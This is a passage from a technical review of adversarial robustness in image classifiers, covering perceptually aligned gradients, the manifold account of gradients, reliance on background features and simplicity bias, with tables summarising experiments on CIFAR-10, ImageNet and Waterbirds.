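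All three methods gave the same pattern. With little or no penalty, off-manifold perturbations changed the output more than on-manifold ones of the same size. As the penalty grew, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, and the gradients came to resemble the score. With even stronger penalties, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients resembled the score less.

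| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | High | High | Perceptually aligned |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Low | Less aligned |

On ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images, increasing the strength of adversarial training at first made the gradients more similar to the score, but training that was too strong lowered both similarity and accuracy. Among existing adversarially trained networks for full-size ImageNet, the more robust ones tended to have gradients more similar to the score.

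In another experiment, each image contained a handwritten digit and the letter A, one above the other in random order. Only the digit determined the label. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

The manifold test is easier to pass than the definition suggests. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the autoencoder leaves 128 on-manifold dimensions and 2,944 off-manifold ones. Even if a typical off-manifold change has less effect than an on-manifold change of the same size, the off-manifold part of the gradient can have up to 23 times the squared length of the on-manifold part, because it covers 23 times as many dimensions. The results show that the penalties reduce off-manifold sensitivity first, but the gradients may still lie mostly off the manifold. The alignment measure also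 compares gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the data distribution, not directly with people's judgements.

Recent work has extended the account to faces. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition network. In adversarially trained networks, the gradients that guide these attacks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find meaningful edits that change a classifier's decision, citing the same account.

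Off-manifold robustness does not determine which on-manifold features a network uses. In the linear example with amplitudes 1 and 3, the core and spurious features both varied in the data, so both lay on the manifold. The penalty moved the network's reliance from one to the other.

### Does alignment produce robustness?

Aligned gradients could be a side effect of robustness or one of its causes. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks on unperturbed images with a loss that decreased as the gradient of each class score moved closer to a chosen direction. The loss depended on the angle between the two, so it did not directly constrain the gradient's size.

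They tried several sources for the chosen direction. A simple one pointed from the current image to a fixed, arbitrarily chosen training image of the class, and another pointed to the average image of the class. The most elaborate took a diffusion model's estimate of how to make the image a more realistic example of the class and subtracted its estimate of how to make the image more realistic in general. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

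| Training | No attack | l2 length 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned toward one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Aligned toward the class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Aligned with the diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, l2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Networks trained with stronger alignment penalties had more recognizable gradients and were more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-aligned network was 65.96% accurate under l2 attack, compared with 46.33% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks.

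The two-pixel example suggests how aligning the gradient with the data manifold can produce robustness, even when the loss doesn't directly penalize the gradient's size. The score must equal 2t on the data, which fixes the part of the gradient along the manifold at (1, 1). Forcing the whole gradient to point along the manifold removes the other part, which reduces the gradient's squared length from 10 to 2.

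It is less clear that the gradients have to be meaningful. If a score equals minus half the squared distance from a stored image, its gradient points at that image. A network could therefore satisfy the one-image target by comparing pixels with ten stored pictures, which is not how people recognize objects. Yet in the ResNet-18, this target gave 84% of the l2 robustness of the diffusion target. In a vision transformer, robustness was 15.47% with the one-image target and 61.02% with the diffusion target, so the better directions mattered more there. The diffusion model may also have supplied information about the images that the other methods lacked.

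Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between gradient size and local edge strength across the pixels of ImageNet images, with both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was −0.45 for a standard Swin Transformer and +0.56 for both the gradient-penalized and the adversarially trained versions. Gradients therefore tended to be larger at edges in the two robust networks and in flat regions in the standard one.

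Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a network with a loss that only rewarded class gradients for matching a map of the image's edges. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, compared with zero for standard training. This was about two thirds of the accuracy reached with the gradient penalty. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 76.80%. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

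Concentrating gradients on edges evidently helps, but a closer match to the edges doesn't reliably mean a more robust network. The edge-trained network's class gradients had a correlation of +0.61 with the edge map, higher than either of the more robust networks. Similar losses based on other gradients did not work well. The edge map also includes the edges of background objects, so a gradient can match it without singling out the object that determines the label.

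### Different gradients, same decisions

The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore changes the logit gradients but not the predictions, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*.

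Suppose the toy bird classifier has the logits 3·x1 + 4·x2 for "waterbird" and −x1 − 2·x2 for "landbird". Subtracting 4·x2 from both changes the waterbird gradient from (3, 4) to (3, 0), so a map of that gradient would show no use of the background. The difference between the logits is still 4·x1 + 6·x2, so the classifier relies on the background exactly as before.

Adding the same function to every logit does not change the loss gradient, but other changes can alter the gradient greatly while barely changing the loss. For example, adding a wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. A sensitivity penalty would discourage such a wave, though a penalty on the loss gradient would still allow any shared addition to the logits.

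The edge loss of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues has the same target for every class. A network could satisfy it by adding one edge-sensitive function to all its logits, which would not change any of its decisions. The large gain in robustness shows that training did more than this, but we cannot infer what a network relies on just from the match between its gradients and edges.

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that they have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as an implicit model of how likely each image is within its class, and that gradients look meaningful when this model is close to the real distribution. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with score matching, which trains the logit gradients to agree with the data distribution, and with a penalty that does the opposite. They then generated images from each network and counted how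 many a separately trained classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The network with the least recognizable images was more accurate than the one trained by score matching, so more meaningful gradients don't always come with better classification. The gradient penalty produced the most recognizable images, even though it contains no explicit model of the data.

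Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels and replaced those pixels with the image's average value. The standard network's accuracy fell less when the pixels were chosen using the gradient-penalized network's gradients than when they were chosen using the standard network's own. The penalized gradients were better at identifying which pixels mattered to a different network, so they reflect, at least in part, the images and not the network that produced them.

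### Do the gradients mark the pixels that matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked the pixels of every image by the size of a network's gradient. They made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked ones, then trained new networks on each. If pixels with larger gradients are more useful, the networks trained on the first dataset should be more accurate.

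For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest. Keeping only the largest-gradient pixels gave lower accuracy than keeping the same number of smallest-gradient pixels, whenever that number was below 40% of the image. For adversarially trained networks, the largest-gradient pixels were more informative, and their advantage grew with the size of the attacks used in training.

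To find out why, Shah and colleagues made images by stacking two blocks in random order, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other with a fixed square pattern. Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so both relied on the digit. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

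Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage for a gradient that marks places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the signal appears in one of several positions, and at least one maximum-margin solution has an equally large gradient at all of them.

Adversarial training can remove the leakage, as a small example shows. Suppose an input has five positions. One holds the label, +1 or −1, and the others hold zero. One rule adds up the five values, so its slope is 1 at every position. A second rule sets values between −0.35 and 0.35 to zero, moves the rest 0.35 closer to zero, divides them by 0.65 so that 1 still gives 1, and adds the results. Its slope is 1.54 at the occupied position and zero at the others. Both rules use the same feature and classify every unperturbed input correctly.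 If the label is +1 and an attacker lowers all five values by 0.35, the first rule's output drops from 1 to −0.75, which has the wrong sign, while the second's drops only to 0.46.

The second rule's gradient is far easier to interpret, but switching from the first rule to the second only removes slope where it served no purpose. A penalty can therefore make gradients more meaningful without changing the feature that determines the network's decisions on natural inputs.

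### Comparisons with human perception

A stronger test of human-like features is whether people and networks confuse the same images. Engstrom and colleagues' image reconstructions suggest that adversarially trained networks do better on this test, but a large gap remains. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of inputs it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. More robust networks have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' manifolds have far more dimensions than the set of natural images of the class, so these networks still confidently classify many inputs that are unlike any natural example.

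People and robustness-trained networks also make different mistakes on ordinary classes. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) examines cases where one class is mistaken for another more often than the reverse. In people, these asymmetries are weak and broadly spread. Robustness training weakens a network's asymmetries but leaves them narrow, so the network's overall asymmetry index falls within the human range even though its pattern of errors doesn't match the human one.

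Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras and used the gradients to turn images of one animal into the other. When they trained against l-infinity attacks, the classifier relied on the backgrounds instead of the animals, and the method did not produce meaningful translations.

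## Does smoothness increase reliance on misleading cues such as backgrounds?

The horse-and-zebra classifier is not the only network that relied on backgrounds. In several tests, moving an object to an unusual background hurt the performance of adversarially trained networks more than that of standard ones. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for this and tests it on twenty networks.

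### Why an attack can push weight onto spurious features

Their model is a linear regression. The inputs X are jointly Gaussian, and the number to predict is

Y = θ*·X + W,

where W is random noise and the true weights θ* are zero for every spurious feature. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information to them. With enough data, standard training therefore ignores them.

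An attacker who can change the inputs by up to ε in the lp norm can enlarge any prediction error by exactly ε·‖θ‖q, where lq is the dual norm. The errors are Gaussian, so if their standard deviation is σ, their average absolute value is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.80σ. Squaring the enlarged error and averaging gives the adversarial loss:

σ² + 1.60·ε·σ·‖θ‖q + ε²·‖θ‖q².

Because the model is linear, this is exact, not a first-order approximation. For any given gradient norm ‖θ‖q, the loss is lowest when the ordinary error σ is lowest. Once the attack makes a large weight on the core feature add too much to the loss, a correlated spurious feature can supply some of the output that weight would have produced.

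Suppose one core feature equals Y and has a standard deviation of 1, and one spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with Y. The table shows the solution with the lowest error when the gradient norm has to fall from 1 to 0.5. Each entry is how much the output changes when a feature changes by one standard deviation.

| Norm that limits the attack | Core, equal scales | Spurious, equal scales | Core, spurious scale 3 | Spurious, spurious scale 3 |
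|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| l2 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| l-infinity | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Under an l1 or l2 limit, the attacker must divide a limited total perturbation among the features. If the model uses only the core feature, the attacker can put the whole perturbation there, so spreading the weight over more features makes the attack less effective. An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so each extra feature the model uses gives the attacker another input to exploit. The spurious feature then helps only if it produces more output per unit of weight than the core feature, which is the amplitude rule again. In this example, its standard deviation times its correlation must exceed 1, so its standard deviation must be above 1.25.

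Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core features and three spurious ones. Under l1 and l2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with the size of the attack. Under l-infinity attacks, it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. With very strong l1 attacks, all the weights become equal, so the three spurious features hold 60% of the total regardless of how well each predicts Y. When they disrupted the correlations, performance always fell more for models that could use all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

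The theory assumes unlimited data and puts core and spurious features in separate parts of the input. This separation suits backgrounds reasonably well but not, for example, the color of an object. The theory also can't show adversarial training reducing reliance on a spurious feature, because standard training already ignores the spurious features in this setting.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

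Moayeri and colleagues used ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet. Ten were trained against l2 attacks, with ε from 0.25 to 5, and ten against l-infinity attacks, with ε from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The table compares them with standard networks of the same architectures.

| Test | Sign of greater reliance on backgrounds | l2 networks | l-infinity networks |
|---|---|---|---|
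| ImageNet-9 | Larger gap between accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Larger gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object does less harm, relative to noise on the background | Yes | Yes |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | The same comparison for core and other regions | Yes | No |

ImageNet-9 is the set of cut-and-paste pictures that Xiao and colleagues made. When same-class backgrounds were switched to random ones, the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the one trained against the strongest l2 attacks lost 18.9%. On both ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, the accuracy gap grew almost steadily with ε, the maximum attack size used in training.

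RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M gave different results for l-infinity training. RIVAL10 has ten broad classes, while Salient ImageNet-1M keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that with so many classes, a small change to the background is enough to make it match a different class. The background would then have a small scale in the theory's sense, and the theory would give no reason to expect l-infinity training to favor it. They did not measure these scales.

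They also compared the networks' accuracy on two sets of unusual photographs. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to the whole picture but keeps the link between object and background. ObjectNet consists of photographs that people took of household objects at home, in unusual places and from unusual angles. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was roughly the same fraction of ImageNet accuracy for all the networks, but on ObjectNet that fraction was lower for the adversarially trained ones.

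Moayeri and colleagues attribute the ObjectNet result to backgrounds, but the angles of the objects may matter as much. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) describes a tool that lets people alter a scene and watch a network's predictions change. Users of the tool noticed that an adversarially trained network was unusually sensitive to rotation. A follow-up with a different network confirmed the sensitivity for three of four computer-generated objects.

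The main results also held for five other network designs trained against l2 attacks, and for wider ResNet-50s. But some of the wider networks trained against l-infinity attacks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the one with standard training did. Moayeri and colleagues' theory can explain why a network trained against these attacks would ignore a spurious feature, but they leave open why it would rely on the feature less than it would after standard training.

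### Lower accuracy and frozen features

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary images, which complicates these comparisons. The standard ResNet-50 scores 75.8% on ImageNet, and the one trained against the strongest l2 attacks scores 56.1%. Xiao and colleagues, whose work *Corner Cases* (2025) reviews, found that less accurate networks tend to rely more on backgrounds even without adversarial training. Dividing the gap by the network's accuracy, as in the 18.9% figure, corrects for the network having less accuracy to lose, but not for the tendency of less accurate networks to rely more on backgrounds.

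Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. At each of the five attack strengths, the l2 and l-infinity networks have similar accuracy on ImageNet (56.1% and 54.5% for the ResNet-50s at the strongest attacks). Yet background reliance increased more consistently in the l2 networks, as the theory predicts. A more direct check would compare an adversarially trained network with a standard one of similar accuracy, such as the ResNet-50 trained with an l2 limit of 1 (70.4%) and a standard ResNet-18 (69.8%).

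For the Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues froze the ImageNet features and trained only a new last layer on Waterbirds, so the result doesn't show what adversarial training on Waterbirds itself would do. Since every last layer had the same kind of training, the larger gaps must come from the frozen features, which either carry less information about the bird or make the background easier to use. The last layers also learned from the unbalanced Waterbirds training set. Training them on balanced data, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, would show how much information about the bird the features still contain.

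### Other tests of backgrounds

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* also includes a harder version of the ImageNet-9 test, which searches for the natural background most likely to mislead the network. A standard ResNet-50 classified 22.3% of the objects correctly whatever the background, compared with 12.3% for one trained against l2 attacks. Guessing would give 11.1%.

*ImageNet-E* (2023) uses an image generator to edit one property of an animal photograph at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one lost after the edits. Before editing, the standard network classified 92.69% of the photographs correctly and the adversarially trained one 81.96%.

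| Edit | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Background made simpler | 7.30 | 4.75 |
| Background made more complex | 13.35 | 13.62 |
| Random background | 13.34 | 15.25 |
| Background chosen to mislead | 29.92 | 37.87 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.26 | 25.51 |
| Object rotated | 25.12 | 31.96 |

The adversarially trained network lost less accuracy when the background became simpler, perhaps because the edit removed fine texture that the network already didn't rely on. It lost more when the object was shrunk and rotated, so some of its weakness is unrelated to backgrounds. This also supports the doubt about ObjectNet.

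*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa et al., 2024) kept the object in each photograph and generated a new background around it. Adversarially trained ResNets lost a lot of accuracy on backgrounds with new colors or textures. But on backgrounds optimized to mislead a standard ResNet-50, those trained against stronger attacks did better. Such backgrounds probably exploit weaknesses of standard networks that robust ones don't share. Malik and colleagues started with photographs that a group of standard networks usually classified correctly, which favors standard networks.

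Most of this evidence comes from ResNets, and few studies have directly tested how much newer robust designs rely on backgrounds. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) examines inverse adversarial training, which also uses perturbations that make the network more confident in the right answer. As these perturbations grew stronger, the regions that activated the network overlapped more with the background, and this overlap increased more than it did under ordinary adversarial training.

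*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared recent designs with people in a broader test. The study used four robust networks, including two transformers, to generate 1,008 images on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, for example one answering "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but the average had to be near 50% because exactly one of the two networks could match a person on each image. A more informative result is that 17 other robust networks, which weren't used to make the images, matched people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. This is evidence that the networks differ from people, but not that they rely on backgrounds, because the test doesn't identify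 the cues behind the disagreements.

### A misleading cue that made a network more robust

Moayeri and colleagues found a case where spurious features reduced adversarial vulnerability, although some researchers had argued that such features cause it. They gave most CIFAR-10 images in the first five classes a red tint and most in the other five a green tint, and reversed the tints in the remaining images. They then trained ResNet-18s in the standard way and attacked them on test images with the same mix of tints.

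The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the network was. Accuracy under attack rose more than ordinary accuracy, up to four times as much, probably because the tint was too large for a typical attack to remove. The tint raised one color channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a common attack limit is 8/255, or about 0.03. Changing the brightness instead of the color had a similar effect.

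In a more natural version using ImageNet-9, Moayeri and colleagues fine-tuned networks either on pictures whose backgrounds matched the object's class or on pictures with random backgrounds. They then tested each network on the kind of picture it was fine-tuned on. Matching backgrounds improved accuracy, and in nearly every case they improved accuracy under adversarial attack even more.

These experiments show that a spurious cue can become more useful under attack, as long as it remains reliable. Training that rewards robustness may therefore encourage networks to use the cue. The tint experiment doesn't test whether adversarial training has this effect, because its networks had standard training.

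### When an attack reduces reliance on a spurious feature

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study classification with a noisy core feature. The core feature alone leaves some examples uncertain, so even the best standard classifier also uses the spurious feature. In this setting, adversarial training can either reduce or increase reliance on the spurious feature.

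They replace adversarial training with a two-stage procedure that is easier to analyze:

1. Fit the best linear classifier to the original data.
2. Perturb every example once to mislead that classifier, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data.

They then compare the two classifiers on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Each feature forms one Gaussian cluster per class, centered at μ and −μ. A feature's separability is μ² divided by its variance, and a feature with high separability is easy to classify. The fraction ζ of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label also matters.

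In this model, l2 perturbations generally increase reliance on the spurious feature. L-infinity perturbations can reduce it for a wide range of feature separabilities when the spurious correlation is moderate, but when the correlation is very strong, they reduce it only if the core feature is more separable than the spurious one.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both features have a variance of 1, the core clusters are centered at ±1, and the spurious clusters are centered at ±1.5. After multiplying by the label, the core feature averages 1 and the spurious feature averages 1.5·(2ζ − 1). An l-infinity attack lowers both averages by the same amount, so it removes a larger share of the smaller average.

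| Spurious feature agrees with label | Averages before attack (core, spurious) | After an attack of 0.3 | Spurious relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1, 0.75 | 0.7, 0.45 | Falls from 0.75 to 0.64 |
| 95% | 1, 1.35 | 0.7, 1.05 | Rises from 1.35 to 1.50 |

An l2 attack instead divides its budget in proportion to the first classifier's weights. That classifier gives the spurious feature less weight than its average alone would justify, because the core feature already provides much of the same information. The attack therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious feature's average than of the core feature's.

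Wang and colleagues' results may explain why the wider ResNets relied less on backgrounds after l-infinity training. In their simulations, ordinary adversarial training gave much the same pattern as the two-stage procedure. But they tested only linear classifiers on synthetic data with two input values. Separability is difficult to measure in photographs, so we can't yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will make a given image classifier rely more or less on misleading cues.

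### Plain gradient penalties

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tested an input-gradient penalty directly on two datasets with spurious features, Waterbirds and CelebA-Hair. In CelebA-Hair, a network has to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond or dark. Most of the blond celebrities in the training photographs are women, so gender is a spurious feature, and standard networks do badly on blond men. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-34s in percent.

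| Training | CelebA-Hair, worst group | CelebA-Hair, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.90 | 94.90 | 62.90 | 87.70 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 82.66 | 92.12 | 58.18 | 85.50 |
| Yang and colleagues' penalty | 85.62 | 92.30 | 63.78 | 86.48 |

The same kind of penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and reduced it on Waterbirds. Feature size could explain the difference. In CelebA, changing hair from dark to blond changes many pixels by a large amount, while the facial details that indicate gender are finer. In Waterbirds, the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird. A penalty that favors large changes in the input would therefore help on CelebA and hurt on Waterbirds, as Yang and colleagues observed, though they did not test this explanation. Some of the CelebA gain could also come from the network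 predicting "blond" more readily for everyone, which would help with blond men and slightly lower overall accuracy.

Yang and colleagues' own explanation is that the usual penalty smooths the score of only one class at a time. Their alternative penalizes the gradient of

log(e^(f1) + e^(f2) + … + e^(fC)),

where f1 to fC are the logits. It gave the better worst-group result on both datasets, but the formula alone can't explain this. Subtracting this same quantity from every logit reduces the penalty to zero without changing a single prediction. The improvement must therefore depend on how training responds to the penalty.

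They also used Shah and colleagues' images of a digit stacked with an irrelevant pattern. The input-gradient penalty raised accuracy under l-infinity attack from zero to 21.1%, but a measure of how much the output depended on the pattern fell only from 3.66 to 3.46. Adversarial training with PGD reduced that measure to 2.31. So a network can become noticeably more robust while its explanations still highlight something irrelevant.

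### How gradients can look meaningful when a network relies on backgrounds

Adversarially trained networks can still rely more on backgrounds even though their gradients often trace recognizable objects. In Srinivas and colleagues' theory, a background that predicts the label counts as part of the signal, so the theory gives no reason to expect the network to ignore it. Adversarial training did suppress a letter in their experiment, but that letter carried no information about the label.

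People may judge a gradient map by whether they recognize what it shows, but background features such as a shoreline or a row of trees are as recognizable as a wing. In *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, users of the tool called pictures of what the adversarially trained network's neurons respond to more "intuitive" or "cartoonish" than those of the standard network. Two of them also found that the adversarially trained network was highly sensitive to backgrounds. It gave the label "race car" a probability of only 11% when the car was on grass and 7% when it was on plain green.

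Adversarial training could increase reliance on backgrounds without making the network respond to them more strongly. Relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that faint patterns people can't see carry real information about the object. If adversarial training discards these patterns, the background makes up a larger share of the information that remains. Kirichenko and colleagues' test on plain grey backgrounds would help to distinguish this loss of information from a stronger response to backgrounds, since accuracy should recover there only if the background is overriding information that the network still has.

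## Does smoothness strengthen or weaken the preference for simple features?

Many researchers attribute shortcuts to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest features that predict the label. For example, blue water takes less computation to recognize than the shape of a wing, so a network may use the water to classify a bird. A sensitivity penalty might strengthen this bias because smooth functions also seem simple, but the effect depends on how one measures simplicity.

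### Measures that disagree

Measures of a function's simplicity include the number of straight pieces in its decision boundary, its frequency (how rapidly it oscillates), its sensitivity to input changes, and its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, treat frequency and sensitivity as approximations to Kolmogorov complexity, but these measures can rank two functions in opposite orders.

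Suppose a feature takes values between −1 and 1, and the two classes occupy alternating stretches of this range, called slabs. A 5-slab feature has five slabs separated by gaps of 0.1, and a 7-slab feature has seven separated by gaps of 0.3. A classifier's score must be +1 on one class and −1 on the other. The simplest curve that does this stays level on each slab and crosses each gap in a straight line.

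| Measure | 5-slab, gaps of 0.1 | 7-slab, gaps of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of class | 4 | 6 |
| Total rise and fall of the score | 8 | 12 |
| Steepest slope | 20 | 6.7 |
| Average squared slope | 80 | 40 |

The 5-slab feature is simpler by number of class changes or by the score's total movement, but the 7-slab feature is simpler by steepest slope or average squared slope, because the score can cross its wide gaps gradually. Frequency gives no clear ranking, since the 7-slab score alternates more often but the 5-slab score has sharper edges, which contain high frequencies.

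### Networks that ignore complex features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) builds datasets from features like these. It measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to predict the label from it as well as possible. One dataset has 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly by itself. The first is linear, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. The other 49 are 5-slab features.

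To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Shuffling keeps the overall distribution of each feature but breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features left it perfect and did not change the distribution of the networks' scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, as did a wide network trained on data with 249 slab features. When the data had no linear feature, however, networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

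The preference for simple features can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of 49 seven-slab features allowed 100%. Networks still used only the linear feature and got about 95% of test examples right, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. In related tests, dropout, weight penalties and different optimizers didn't remove the preference. Starting from a network that already used slab features reduced it.

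Shah and colleagues prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, using a linear feature and a 3-slab feature. The 3-slab feature is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. It is therefore uncorrelated with the label, so early training steps push the network only weakly toward using it. They push the network strongly toward the linear feature, which soon fits the data and leaves little error for the slab feature to correct. On this account, the network relies on the linear feature because gradient descent finds it first, whether or not it gives the smoothest classifier.

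### What the widest margin would require

The smoothest classifier for the 50-feature dataset uses every feature. The gaps in that dataset are 0.2 wide, so a score based on one feature can go from −1 to +1 with a slope of 10. Averaging the scores from all d features still gives ±1 on every example, but the input gradient of the average has a length of at most

(1/d) · √d · 10 = 10/√d.

For d = 50, this is 1.4. An attacker can change the one-feature classifier's decision by moving an example by 0.1, but must move it by at least 0.71 to change the average's decision. A maximum-margin solution would therefore use both simple and complex features. It is also far more complex, measured by the number of linear pieces, than the classifier that training finds.

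Adversarial training rewards large margins, so one might expect it to make networks use the complex features. Shah and colleagues tested this on data with ten 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features, with the same gaps as in the table above. The calculation for averages guarantees a margin of 0.16 from the 5-slab features alone, 0.47 from the 7-slab features alone, and 0.50 from the best combination of all twenty. Their estimates are higher, at 0.30 for the 5-slab features and 0.62 for all twenty, probably because few of the 6,000 training examples lie at the edges of their slabs. A classifier therefore has to use 7-slab features to be fully robust to attacks larger than 0.30.

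Adversarial training never produced such a classifier. With l2 attacks of up to 0.25, networks with two layers of 1,000 units reached 100% accuracy with and without the attack, but they used only the 5-slab features, and shuffling the 7-slab features changed nothing. With attacks of 0.30 or more, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Narrower networks, with 200 units per layer, collapsed at 0.2, and widening the layers to 2,000 units didn't help.

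Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to optimization, since the networks were large enough to represent the maximum-margin classifier and standard training could learn the 7-slab features from the same amount of data. Adversarial training did increase the margin somewhat by combining several 5-slab features. It thus spread reliance among equally simple features but not to the more complex 7-slab features, even though these had wider gaps.

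They also tested images with a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. As in Kirichenko's similar test, standard networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Adversarial training with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, and the networks still used only the digit. (The table of results reports about 50% accuracy with the photographs shuffled, but this fits the paper's conclusion only if the digits were shuffled instead.)

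This is weaker evidence about simplicity than the slab experiment. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a white stroke on black remains visible after a change of 0.3, but most of the differences between a car and a truck probably don't. Training for robustness would then favor the digit, however simple or complex it is. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports a method for finding networks that use the photograph, so neglecting it isn't inevitable.

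### Robust classifiers may have to be more complex

Nakkiran (2019) argues in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that networks may fail to become robust because robust classification needs more complex functions. Tsipras and colleagues had constructed a task on which no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran instead assumes that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to recognize images robustly, and constructs tasks on which every simple classifier fails at robust classification.

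In one of these tasks, each of n inputs equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, with probability 0.51, and −y otherwise. Adding up the inputs gives an accurate linear classifier. With n = 40,000 and y = +1, the sum averages 800 with a standard deviation of 200, so it has the wrong sign about three times in 100,000. (The paper gives the average per input as 0.01 instead of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Random noise of up to 0.5 on each input barely affects accuracy, but an attacker who lowers every input by 0.5 reduces the sum by 20,000, which is enough to make it negative.

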